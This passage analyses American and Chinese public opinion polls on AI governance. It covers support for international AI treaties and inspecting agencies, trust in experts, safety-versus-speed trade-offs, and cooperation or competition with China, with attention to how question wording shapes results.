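The RAND result looks less odd beside Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with keeping the United States ahead in technology. Gallup asked how the country should develop its AI technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 61% preferred to work with partners: 42% with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, and 19% with a smaller group of the closest allies. Another 14% wanted the United States to work independently.

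The question is about building AI, and none of the options involves limiting it. A coalition that shares chips, data and researchers could well speed up development. 79% of respondents considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and friendly countries can help with that. China was not among the possible partners, so the answers don't show whether respondents would support a treaty with it.

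Gallup's result fits with RAND's, because in both surveys Americans liked the idea of building or running AI together with other countries. It does not show whether the task or the label matters more, because Gallup's "allies and friendly countries" sounds at least as welcoming as RAND's "partnership", and much friendlier than "international organisations".

Among Democrats, 58% chose the broad coalition, compared with 30% of Republicans. This 28-point gap is much larger than the 11-point gap in the Chicago Council's question about an AI treaty. Part of the difference comes from the question's format, since a Republican who would approve of a broad coalition if asked about it alone may still prefer a smaller one when offered both. Only 19% of Republicans chose working independently.

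Gallup's questions on rules show how much the number of permitted answers matters. In its survey, 54% said the US government should create rules for AI companies, 53% said the companies should work together on a shared set, and 16% would let each company make its own. These shares total more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. The federal government's 54% is about two and a half times the 21% it received when the Council allowed only one answer. If the share for international organisations had grown in the same proportion, it would have been about 13%. This estimate is rough because the two surveys differ in other ways, but it suggests that international bodies would trail the federal government even if people could pick both.

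### Trust in experts and in international bodies

Older data offer little support for the idea that Americans distrust international bodies more than their own government. In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 adults how much confidence they had in various organisations to manage AI in the public's best interest. Each person rated five organisations drawn at random from a list of 15, so roughly 670 people rated each one, and nobody had to choose between them.

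Respondents had about as much confidence in the United Nations as in the federal and state governments. Some 26% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the federal government, compared with 41% for technology companies as a group. Intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN ranked fairly high. If people trusted the United Nations and the federal government about equally, the federal government's large lead in the Council's 2025 survey may reflect its legal authority more than its reputation.

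CERN and the United Nations both belong to their member countries, so the gap between their ratings suggests that Americans don't object to an organisation simply because it is international. They seem to prefer scientists to diplomats. But the comparison is limited because few Americans know CERN, and respondents read a short description before rating it. Even then, about one in five had no opinion on the less familiar organisations. CERN has also had fewer chances to disappoint people than the United Nations, which has been in the news for decades.

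These ratings are more than eight years old, and trust in the industry may have fallen since. In September 2026, 24% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. That is 17 points lower than the 2018 figure for "tech companies", but people may trust companies more readily than their leaders, so the difference doesn't measure a decline. The ranking of the other organisations may also have changed.

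The preference for experts has been much more stable. In 2018, university researchers were among the groups most trusted to develop AI, with 50% expressing confidence in them. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, reports that independent experts outside government and the AI industry are the most trusted to regulate AI. Including the Council's 26% for researchers, experts came first or close to it in four surveys over eight years.

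"Independent experts" is an attractive answer partly because it avoids the question of who would appoint, pay and empower them. Experts cannot fine a company or enter a data centre unless a government gives them the power to do so. The computer scientists in one survey seem to have recognised this. Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* describes a poll of professors at leading American research universities, in which 37% wanted a new federal department to regulate AI and 22% preferred a global organisation or treaty. Another 16% chose Congress, 4% the White House and 3% the private sector. Even these professors preferred a national body to a global one, although the global option did far better than the 5% it received from the public. Including the word "treaty" may have helped, since professors could choose international rules without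 choosing an international bureaucracy.

The safest inference is that people would trust a global AI agency more if scientists visibly did its testing and inspecting. That trust might not survive the agency's first dispute with a national government. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, is made up of countries, and Iran's government has rarely seen their decisions about Iran as neutral science.

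### A global agency with inspectors

The most direct American poll on a global AI agency dates from February 2024. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,610 registered voters for the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, using volunteers from online panels. In 2023, OpenAI and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had both called for an international body to oversee powerful AI, and the survey presented voters with a concrete proposal based on that idea.

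About 2,400 of the respondents read that proposal, a two-part treaty on large-scale AI programs. Member countries would agree on regulations, for instance that human operators can always shut a program down and that developers protect it against hackers. An international agency would then inspect each country's large AI projects to check that they follow the regulations. Members would have to disclose information about their programs and accept inspections, and non-members would come under pressure to do the same. Unlike the treaty questions from the Chicago Council and YouGov, this one described how an agency would check compliance.

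After a briefing and one argument on each side, 77% of respondents favoured the proposal and 23% opposed it. The survey also asked about a new federal agency for AI, so the two results can be compared to see how much difference the international element made.

| | International treaty with an inspecting agency | New federal AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| All voters in favour | 77% | 74% |
| Democrats | 84% | 81% |
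| Republicans | 71% | 68% |
| Independents | 71% | 68% |
| Rated it 6 or higher out of 10 for acceptability | 67% | 67% |

The two columns are almost the same, including the 13-point gap between the parties. The international version's 3-point lead is too small to mean much, especially as voters read different arguments about each proposal. Most respondents seem to have reacted to the prospect of someone controlling powerful AI and cared little whether the controller was American. The British polls on superintelligence showed the same pattern.

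The 77% may not measure support for the agency, because the final question did not mention it. According to the questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2024), that question was whether the United States should actively work with other nations on "an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs". The reminder of the proposal just before it also left out the inspections. The Program for Public Consultation's press release, *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), nevertheless presents the figure as support for an agency with the authority to monitor and inspect. Some respondents may have liked the treaty but disliked the agency, and they could not express that in their answer to the final question.

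Voters almost certainly had the agency in mind, however, because they had just read an argument against the treaty that was almost entirely about it. According to the argument, a global agency would gain sweeping authority to enter private businesses and inspect their property, which would violate national sovereignty, and it would surely abuse this power. The argument was convincing to 58% of voters, including 62% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Since 77% favoured the treaty, at least a third of all voters must have found the argument convincing and supported the treaty anyway. Many Americans evidently see an intrusive agency as a real drawback but would accept it, at least in a survey.

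Some supporters were not enthusiastic. Respondents also rated the proposal's acceptability from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Only 67% rated it above 5, so at least 10 of the 77 percentage points of support came from people who found it no better than tolerable. These supporters might be the first to withdraw their support if a senator began talking about foreign inspectors in American data centres. No pollster appears to have asked American voters about this proposal again since 2024.

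Support for a treaty with a global agency was 77%, but only 5% would make international organisations most responsible. Much of this gap comes from moving from an approval question to a forced choice, because support for the federal government falls similarly. In the Maryland survey, 74% supported a federal AI agency. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harris survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Yet only 21% of respondents named the federal government when the Council made them choose.

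The fall is much steeper for international bodies. If their support had shrunk in the same proportion as the federal government's, about 22% would have put them first, 17 points more than actually did. That gap is a rough estimate because it combines surveys with different samples and wordings, but it is too large for the question format alone to explain. Many Americans who accept a global agency apparently want it to work alongside national regulators rather than above them. The Maryland proposal suited this preference well because national governments would write the rules and the agency would check that governments followed them.

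## Polls on competing or cooperating with China over AI

The treaty that most voters favoured in the Maryland survey would achieve little if China stayed out of it. Large majorities of Americans want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, equally large majorities want safety rules even if they slow development, and many people hold both views. The two are harder to reconcile when respondents must choose between safety and keeping the lead, and the results then depend heavily on how the question describes losing the lead.

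### How much Americans want to lead

In a RAND survey from spring 2025, 72% of Americans rated the importance of the U.S. leading the world in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and the same share rated their concern about China leading at 6 or more. American leadership got a 10, meaning critical to the national interest, from 37% of respondents, and 38% rated their concern about China a 10 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, RAND, 2025).

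RAND's conclusion that the public appears to regard winning the AI race as a top national priority is stronger than the ratings support. Respondents did not compare AI leadership with any other goal, and a rating of 6 is only just above the middle of the scale. About 56% gave an 8 or more, a much smaller majority than gave a 6 or more.

The choice of cut-off also explains much of the difference between later polls. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from late June 2026, 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. Another 34% considered it somewhat important, which brings the total to 77%, close to the 79% in Gallup's 2025 survey who thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew's question does not name China, but it follows a question about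 whether the United States or China is more advanced (Pew Research Center, 2026), so many respondents probably had China in mind.

Some people reject the idea of an AI race when a poll offers that option. For the *AI and China Survey* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters in early May 2026 on behalf of American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants to stop sales of advanced AI chips to China. Winning the AI race was very important to 32% and somewhat important to 18%. A quarter chose the answer that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. The summary gives a combined 54% for the two "important" answers, but the published categories add up to 50%. Without the "not a race" option, many who chose it would presumably have called winning at least somewhat important, bringing the total closer to Gallup's.

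Republicans and older people care most about the US leading in AI. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important, as did 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. Older voters were also the most worried about AI in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, so wanting the US to lead does not seem to reflect enthusiasm for the technology.

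Americans' concern about Chinese AI may largely reflect concern about China in general. In the Reagan Institute's *U.S. NATIONAL SURVEY OF FOREIGN POLICY ATTITUDES* (2026), conducted in May and June, 75% were concerned about China developing more advanced AI than the United States, compared with 78% a year earlier. About half of the survey's 1,254 respondents answered this question, so the change is well within the margin of error. The same respondents were about equally concerned about ten other Chinese activities, from 71% for China becoming the world's biggest economy to 82% for its role in the fentanyl trade.

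RAND's data support this interpretation. People who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. If the worry is mainly about China, better relations with Beijing would probably reduce it more than reassurance about the technology would.

### Safety rules against speed

Gallup's 2025 survey also asked whether the government should prioritize maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant reducing those rules. Vigers and Lall report that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

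Gallup asked the same people both questions, so if 79% thought an American advantage was important and 80% preferred to keep the rules, at least 59% held both views. The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 gives a similar result. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% agreed on the importance of staying ahead of China and 81% thought safety should come before innovation, so at least half of Americans agreed with both. Claims Journal adds that it is unclear how respondents would rank the two goals.

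A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, conducted on almost the same days, asked 2,140 people how important various goals should be in the US government's approach to AI. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Labow adds that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans prioritised human control, but the parties differed more on competition. Respondents could rate every goal highly, so their answers don't show which goals they would put first if they had to choose.

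People can consistently want the US both to compete and to cooperate with China on AI, particularly if they fear other humans more than AI itself. A September Quinnipiac University poll found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Someone who mainly fears misuse might worry about a hostile government having the best AI, and so see an American lead as a kind of safety measure.

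Gallup's 80% is probably close to the upper limit of support for caution. The word "maintain" implies that the rules already exist, so respondents who preferred speed had to be willing to weaken them. The question also includes data security, which appeals to people who have never thought about dangerous AI. It mentions slower development but not the possibility that anyone might overtake the United States.

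### When caution could cost the lead

Mentioning China does not necessarily reduce support for caution. In December 2025, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm surveyed 1,001 registered voters, randomly selected from a voter file, for Fox News. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question mentioned China only as a reason for speed. The careful option mentioned no downside, so a respondent could choose it while assuming that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

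In late June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious path for AI, asked 1,040 people two questions of this kind. TIME published the results. On the first question, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach included preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter could choose it out of worry about China.

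In the institute's second question, which named China, half of the respondents wanted the United States to use its lead to impose safety limits and strict testing, so that no country could build a powerful AI system. Another 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. TIME fairly presents these results as scepticism about racing China. But the restrictive option kept the United States ahead and had it impose limits on other countries, so respondents did not have to accept Chinese leadership in return for safety.

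*What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, May 2024) reports a poll by the company Public First that asked respondents to choose between two positions. 43% said the United States should develop new systems rapidly, to stay at the technological frontier and make sure it has the most powerful ones. 35% said it should develop AI responsibly, even if that meant moving more slowly and "letting other countries like China take the lead". The remaining 22% didn't know.

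The report does not name a sponsor. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, wrote its foreword, which calls for regulation that fosters innovation and for efforts to build public support. The AI Policy Institute has opposing preferences, and each organisation published a result that suits its position. Both results could be right, because the questions present very different downsides to caution.

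The best evidence that concern about China reduces support for limiting AI development comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling organisation. It asked respondents the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for limiting rapid development fell from 66% to 50%, while support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%. The results are undated, but the poll is probably from 2023 or soon after, because they describe the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights as a possible basis for future laws.

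Asking the same people twice removes differences between samples, but some respondents will have guessed that the pollster expected them to change their minds, and others will have stuck to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which was larger.

The table puts the questions side by side. Because the share of undecided respondents varies so much, the last column leaves them out.

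| Poll | Role of other countries in the question | Caution | Speed | Caution, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | None | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Speed keeps the US ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% | about 80% |
| America's New Majority Project, first answer | None | 66% | 19% | 78% |
| TIME, June 2024, second question | The US restricts every country, or outpaces China | 50% | 23% | 68% |
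| America's New Majority Project, second answer | China may become the world leader | 50% | 33% | 60% |
| Public First, May 2024 | Caution lets countries like China take the lead | 35% | 43% | 45% |

Support for caution falls from 90% to 45% as the loss to China is stated more explicitly. Other wording also changed from poll to poll, so not all of the drop is due to China. For instance, "responsibly" is vaguer than "rules" and may have sounded weaker. But support falls so regularly that the mention of China probably explains some of the drop. Opinion is also unlikely to have shifted much between May and June 2024, yet support was 45% in one month's poll and 68% in the other's.

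Change Research's April 2026 poll does not easily fit this pattern, because a majority of its 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead over China as a result. Change Research found a similar majority in March 2025, when the stated downside was that American companies would be less competitive globally. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned China. People accept a possible loss more easily than one the question presents as a consequence of their choice, which may partly explain why Public First's result differed.

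The two years between the polls may also explain some of the difference, since Americans had become more worried about AI. In the Fox News poll, 63% were extremely or very worried, up 7 points in two years. Yet the public was still split in September 2026 when Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, a result closer to Public First's than to Change Research's. No pollster seems to have repeated the Public First question, so the size of any change is unknown.

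Party differences are less clear. In the AI Policy Institute's first question in 2024, Democrats and Republicans gave identical answers. Public First found that right-wing respondents were only slightly more likely to prioritize being at the frontier of AI. In September 2026, Goddard singled out Trump's voters as particularly keen to keep the lead. By then Trump had spent months arguing that a slowdown would help China. His supporters may have adopted that argument, but the polls differ too much in wording to prove it.

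Many Americans also do not believe the United States has the lead that these questions assume. In Pew's 2026 survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered the two about equal, and a third were not sure. Someone who believes China is already ahead might think the United States has little to lose by slowing down, or that it has to hurry to catch up. Pollsters who ask about "falling behind" rarely find out which country respondents think is ahead.

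None of the trade-off questions includes the possibility that China accepts the same limits. When Public First asked people to explain their choices, several of those who prioritised being at the frontier of AI objected specifically to slowing down alone. One man wrote that "Other countries will have no limits" and would overtake the United States. An agreement binding both countries would answer his objection if he trusted China to keep it. In the same poll, 59% thought governments should now create an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety and security, a larger share than chose either option in the poll's trade-off question.

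### Cooperation with China in general

Americans have become more willing to cooperate with China since 2024. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs asks whether the United States should undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively work to limit the growth of its power. The share choosing cooperation rose from 40% in 2024 to 53% in a July 2025 survey of 2,148 adults (Chicago Council, *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition*, 2025). In July 2026, 57% chose cooperation and 40% chose limiting China's power (Kafura, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, 2026).

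Democrats drove the first part of this change. Their support for cooperation rose 19 points in a year, to 66% in 2025, compared with 33% among Republicans. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs says this is the largest gap between the parties since it first asked the question in 2006. The Council suggests that Democrats turned against competition with China once Trump ran the policy, and that tariffs raised prices and made trade with China look more attractive. If so, some of the new support reflects opposition to Trump and might fade under a Democratic president who took a hard line on Beijing.

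Republicans were also divided among themselves in 2026. Of those who support Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement, 63% wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans favoured cooperation. MAGA supporters made up 61% of Republicans in the survey, which implies that around 44% of all Republicans favoured cooperation, about 11 points more than a year earlier.

Kafura notes that the overall shift matches the direction of Trump's policy since he met Xi in May. But if Republican voters were simply following Trump, his strongest supporters should have shifted first, and they are the ones resisting. They may have needed more time, since the survey took place two months before the September summit that set up the AI dialogue.

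This friendlier attitude does not extend to advanced technology. In the Council's 2025 survey, 58% considered maintaining the American technological edge a very important goal in relations with China, while 43% said the same of working with China on issues of common concern. Republicans and Democrats were much closer on the first goal (68% and 57%) than on the second (23% and 66%). An AI safety agreement could serve either goal, but Republican voters would probably judge it by whether it protected the country's technological edge.

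Restrictions on technology sales are popular too. In 2025, 68% wanted to prohibit American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, although Democratic support had dropped from 78% to 56% in a year. Another survey by the Council and Ipsos found that about seven in ten still wanted a ban in March 2026 (Montanaro, 2026, *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran*). In the American Compass survey, 58% favored banning all sales of AI chips to China after reading arguments for and against. The AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware. In both parties, more people supported these controls than supported coordinating standards with allies.

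Americans are more open to selling China sensitive technology when they are asked about a deal that gives the United States something in return. The Reagan Institute asked about a trade deal in which the United States would ease restrictions on selling China advanced technology with possible military uses, and China would provide access to rare earth minerals and buy more American farm products. It found 48% in favor and 44% opposed. In the March survey, at most three in ten could have opposed a ban on sensitive sales. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because easing restrictions is a smaller step than ending them, but the Reagan Institute result suggests that a sizeable group of Americans would trade away part of a technological advantage for something concrete.

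Many people also like the idea of a deal without having decided what it should include. When American Compass asked what Trump should do at his May meeting with Xi, 66% wanted him to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation and 12% wanted a hard line that would further separate the two economies. Such a deal even had the support of 55% of the respondents American Compass classifies as the strongest China hawks, who all regarded China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales. Montanaro reports that only 42% of Americans were following news about relations with China at least somewhat closely. If a president announced an agreement, many people would probably approve at first, and most probably wouldn't know the details.

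None of these polls asked whether the United States should sign an AI safety agreement with China. In the closest question, from America's New Majority Project, 74% doubted that the Chinese Communist Party would comply with limits on AI. Support for an agreement binding both countries would probably be higher than the 35% who accepted a slowdown that let China take the lead, because such an agreement removes the main drawback. Support would probably be lower than the 70% of Americans who favored an AI treaty in the Chicago Council's 2023 survey, because that question did not mention China. A single well-worded question could narrow this range considerably. Zhang and Dafoe partly addressed the issue in 2018 by testing how arguments about an AI arms race affect Americans' willingness to cooperate with China.

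### Opinion in China

Much less is known about what Chinese people think of cooperating with the United States on AI. Tsinghua University in Beijing has surveyed Chinese adults about international security, including their views of the United States. These general views are a poor guide to opinion on an AI agreement. Americans who became friendlier towards China still supported limits on technology sales. Similarly, Chinese respondents could dislike the United States and still want both countries to test their AI models.

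Any answers would also be harder to interpret than American ones, because people in China may avoid criticising official policy in a survey. Political scientists have tried to measure this caution with list experiments. The researcher shows one group three harmless statements and asks only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the government. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.6 means about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. People in the second group don't reveal their individual opinions on it unless they agree with all four statements or none.

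In research published in 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90% of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, while list experiments put support at between 50% and 70%. Estimates from list experiments are imprecise, and some people misunderstand the task, but a gap of at least 20 points is hard to dismiss. Chinese respondents probably often answer direct political questions more favourably to the state than they feel.

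Opinions on AI may be less sensitive than opinions on the party, and how caution affects people's answers would depend on the official position at the time. Xi has called for coordination with the United States on AI safety risks, so supporting cooperation is currently the safe answer, and a direct question would probably overstate support. If relations broke down and state media began to describe American proposals as an attempt to hold China back, the same question could understate support. A rise or fall between two Chinese polls might therefore reflect a change in what people consider safe to say more than a change in their opinions.

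Foreign organisations that poll in China also have to work through licensed Chinese survey firms, and the authorities can refuse to approve a questionnaire. Online panels there tend to overrepresent young, educated people in cities, who probably use AI more than villagers do.

A survey experiment would avoid some of these problems. It could compare support for an agreement with mutual inspections to support for one without them. If caution inflates both figures by about the same amount, the difference between them still measures how much the inspections matter, though neither figure measures how many people really favour an agreement. The comparison would fail if inspections were a sensitive subject, which is quite possible when the inspectors would be American.

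## Surveys that present arguments before asking

Voters would hear arguments for and against a real AI treaty, and the race with China would almost certainly be one of them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an early example of the race argument. Just after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "must win the AI war".

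Two American studies gave people arguments before asking for their opinion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation presents the case for and against a proposal and then asks people what they think of it. Zhang and Dafoe instead gave randomly chosen groups different messages about an AI arms race and compared the groups' answers.

### A simulated decision on autonomous weapons

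The Program calls its method a policymaking simulation. Kull and colleagues explain that respondents read a briefing and rate strongly worded arguments on both sides before making a recommendation. Experts from each side review the text beforehand to check that the briefing is balanced and the arguments are the strongest available.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults from volunteer online panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The 20-minute survey covered five domestic proposals, on subjects such as deepfakes, and then a treaty banning autonomous weapons. In the briefing, respondents read that armies might want such weapons because they could deploy thousands without a human operator for each, and that the weapons might hit civilians by mistake. The treaty would let a weapon use AI to find a target but require a human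 to decide whether to fire. A UN agency would enforce the ban, and member countries would have to let it inspect their weapons systems.

Respondents then rated four arguments, in the order shown here. The Program had used the same four in February 2024. The figures are the shares who found each argument very or somewhat convincing.

| Argument | 2024 | 2025 | Democrats, 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Independents, 2025 |
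|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For: weapons that operate on their own are too risky and could kill thousands of civilians | 89% | 81% | 83% | 81% | 75% |
| Against: they would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, and countries that refuse to sign or that cheat would gain an advantage | 54% | 60% | 58% | 65% | 52% |
| Against: existing treaties already prohibit weapons that cannot tell civilians from military targets | 60% | 64% | 62% | 68% | 62% |
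| For: nobody will know how well they make that distinction until they are used in war, and an enemy might hack them | 77% | 74% | 75% | 78% | 64% |

In 2025, a majority of every group found each argument convincing, and at least 41% of respondents were convinced by both the first argument for the treaty and the first one against it. The two sides differed more in the share of respondents who found their arguments very convincing, which was 48% and 34% for the arguments in favor of the treaty and 22% and 24% for those against it.

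In the final vote, 74% favoured the treaty and 26% opposed it. Support was 77% among Democrats and 75% among Republicans, a gap of 2 points, compared with 11 in the Chicago Council's question about an AI treaty. Support was lower among independents, at 63%, but they seem to have made up only about 15% of the sample, so the margin of error on their figure would be at least 7 points.

At least 38% of all respondents found the second opposing argument convincing and still voted for the treaty. Most supporters had therefore heard an objection they took seriously, which an ordinary approval question cannot show.

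### Why support was lower than in 2024

Support for the treaty was 81% in 2024, including 85% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the 7-point drop since then as a small decline, but it is larger than chance would usually produce with samples of about 2,400 and 1,200 people.

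Part of the fall probably comes from who took the survey. The 2024 respondents were registered voters, while the 2025 sample covered all adults and came from different panels. The share who had read or heard at least some news about recent AI developments dropped from 75% to 69%, although AI was in the news far more by 2025. This drop makes sense if the second sample included more people who pay little attention to public affairs.

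The new sample is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because support for the five domestic proposals changed much less (−4 to +2 points). The weapons treaty itself seems to have become less attractive, especially to Democrats, but the survey does not show why.

As the table shows, a larger share of respondents found each argument against the weapons treaty convincing in 2025, but the new sample may simply have been more receptive to objections of any kind. Respondents also found objections to other proposals more convincing. For example, the Program for Public Consultation tested two arguments against banning deepfakes in campaign advertisements. The shares who found them convincing rose from 44% and 45% in 2024 to 53% and 56% in 2025, which were larger increases than for the arguments against the weapons treaty.

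### Whether the arguments changed the result

Everyone in the simulation voted on the treaty only once, after reading the arguments, so the 74% could be higher or lower than the result would have been before they read them.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that 79% of 2,509 adults supported an autonomous weapons treaty in February 2026, including 82% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. The same release covers polls in 39 competitive states and congressional districts that May and June, where support ranged from 69% to 84%. The questionnaire for those local polls, in the program's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), describes the treaty in one sentence, without presenting arguments or mentioning a UN agency. If the national survey used the same short form, as seems likely, a rough comparison puts support 5 points lower in the earlier full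 simulation than in response to a plain question.

In its 2026 survey, the Program also asked again about the treaty on large-scale AI, this time without mentioning an agency or inspections. Support was 77%, the same as in 2024, when voters had read about inspectors and seen an argument on each side. Republican support rose from 71% to 78%, while Democratic support fell slightly, from 84% to 82%.

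The simplest interpretation is that strong arguments on both sides roughly cancel out. However, the surveys took place in different years, and if public support for treaties rose between 2024 and 2026, that rise could have hidden a drop caused by the arguments. The Program could settle this by polling a random half of its respondents without showing them the arguments.

The choice of questions is also a reason to expect high numbers in 2026. The Program for Public Consultation chose them because earlier simulations had found support for the proposals in both parties, according to its report *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). That is sensible for a project about common ground, but it makes the survey a poor guide to how often Americans agree on AI policy in general.

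### Arguments that respondents did not read

A campaign against the treaty could use more than the two opposing arguments in the survey. Neither included an objection to UN inspectors examining American weapons, even though respondents read about the inspections again just before voting. In the Program's 2024 survey, 58% found a similar objection convincing when it was made against a global AI agency. Opponents could also argue that inspections would not work, since a software update could remove the human from the decision after the inspectors had left.

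The survey presented the argument that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage in the same paragraph as two other arguments against it, about accuracy and the safety of soldiers. The 60% who found that paragraph convincing may have been thinking of any of the three. The paragraph also referred only to "countries or terrorist groups" rather than naming a country such as China or Russia, and support for building autonomous weapons rises when people imagine a rival building them first.

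The order of the arguments may have slightly raised support for the treaty. The treaty debate began and ended with arguments in favour, whereas the survey's other debates ended with an opposing argument. The effect is unknown, but randomising the order would have removed it.

Respondents also did not learn where governments stood. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, more than 100 countries support a ban, but the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea and Israel do not. Some Republicans would probably have been less supportive had they known the Trump administration opposed it. The effect could be different now that Trump has told Xi he wants humans involved in major military operations.

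Supporters of the method could reply that the simulation leaves out politicians on purpose, to find out what people conclude when they consider a proposal on its merits. A legislator may reasonably want to know that, but it is a less useful guide to what voters ordinarily think. Of the 2025 respondents, 31% had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI before the survey explained them. The Program also removed people who rushed through the text, which improves the data but makes the sample more attentive than an electorate.

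In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute used a much shorter version of the same idea. Most of its policy questions paired an option with the strongest objection to it. This is closer to what a busy voter might hear, but a single sentence can't present either side fully.

### An experiment on the race with China

A simulation shows how much support remains after a debate, while an experiment can show which argument changes people's minds. Zhang and Dafoe included one in their 2018 survey. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. One group read nothing more. The other three each read a short news article:

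- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The article on the risks of an arms race warned that the race could increase the chance of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The article on common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation.

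Respondents then rated how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could mean joint work between laboratories or common safety standards.

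On average, Americans agreed weakly with both investing more in military AI and cooperation. Their answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Among those who supported cooperation, 29% also wanted to invest more in military AI.

The articles made little difference, except that people who read the Musk article agreed less that the United States should invest more in military AI. They also agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment, while the other groups agreed about equally with both. None of the articles had a clear effect on support for cooperation.

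The size of the one effect is uncertain. Zhang and Dafoe report a 27% decrease in their main text but call it slight in their summary. A drop of more than a quarter in the number of people who agree would not be slight, so the figure more likely means a decrease of 0.27 points on the agreement scale. That is equivalent to about one person in four moving down one step, for example from agreeing to being neutral.

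Only one of the two warnings about war worked, which is also puzzling. People may have found Musk more persuasive than Hawking, or Hawking's appeal to humanity may have distracted from the danger. The result could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements give six effects to test, and with the usual 5% threshold there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one will be statistically significant even if none is real. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which rules out searching the data for a result afterwards but does not remove this risk.

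### Why the nationalist message may have failed

All the groups, including the one without an article, had just read about an arms race with China. The experiment therefore tested whether a nationalist article telling people to stay ahead of China adds anything once they have the race in mind. It did not test the effect of mentioning the race for the first time, so even if the article had no effect, the appeal could still be as useful to a treaty's opponents as they think.

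Many respondents may also have already believed that China was strong in AI research. In another part of the survey, 52% of those asked about China rated its AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 46% of those asked about the United States said the same of American research.

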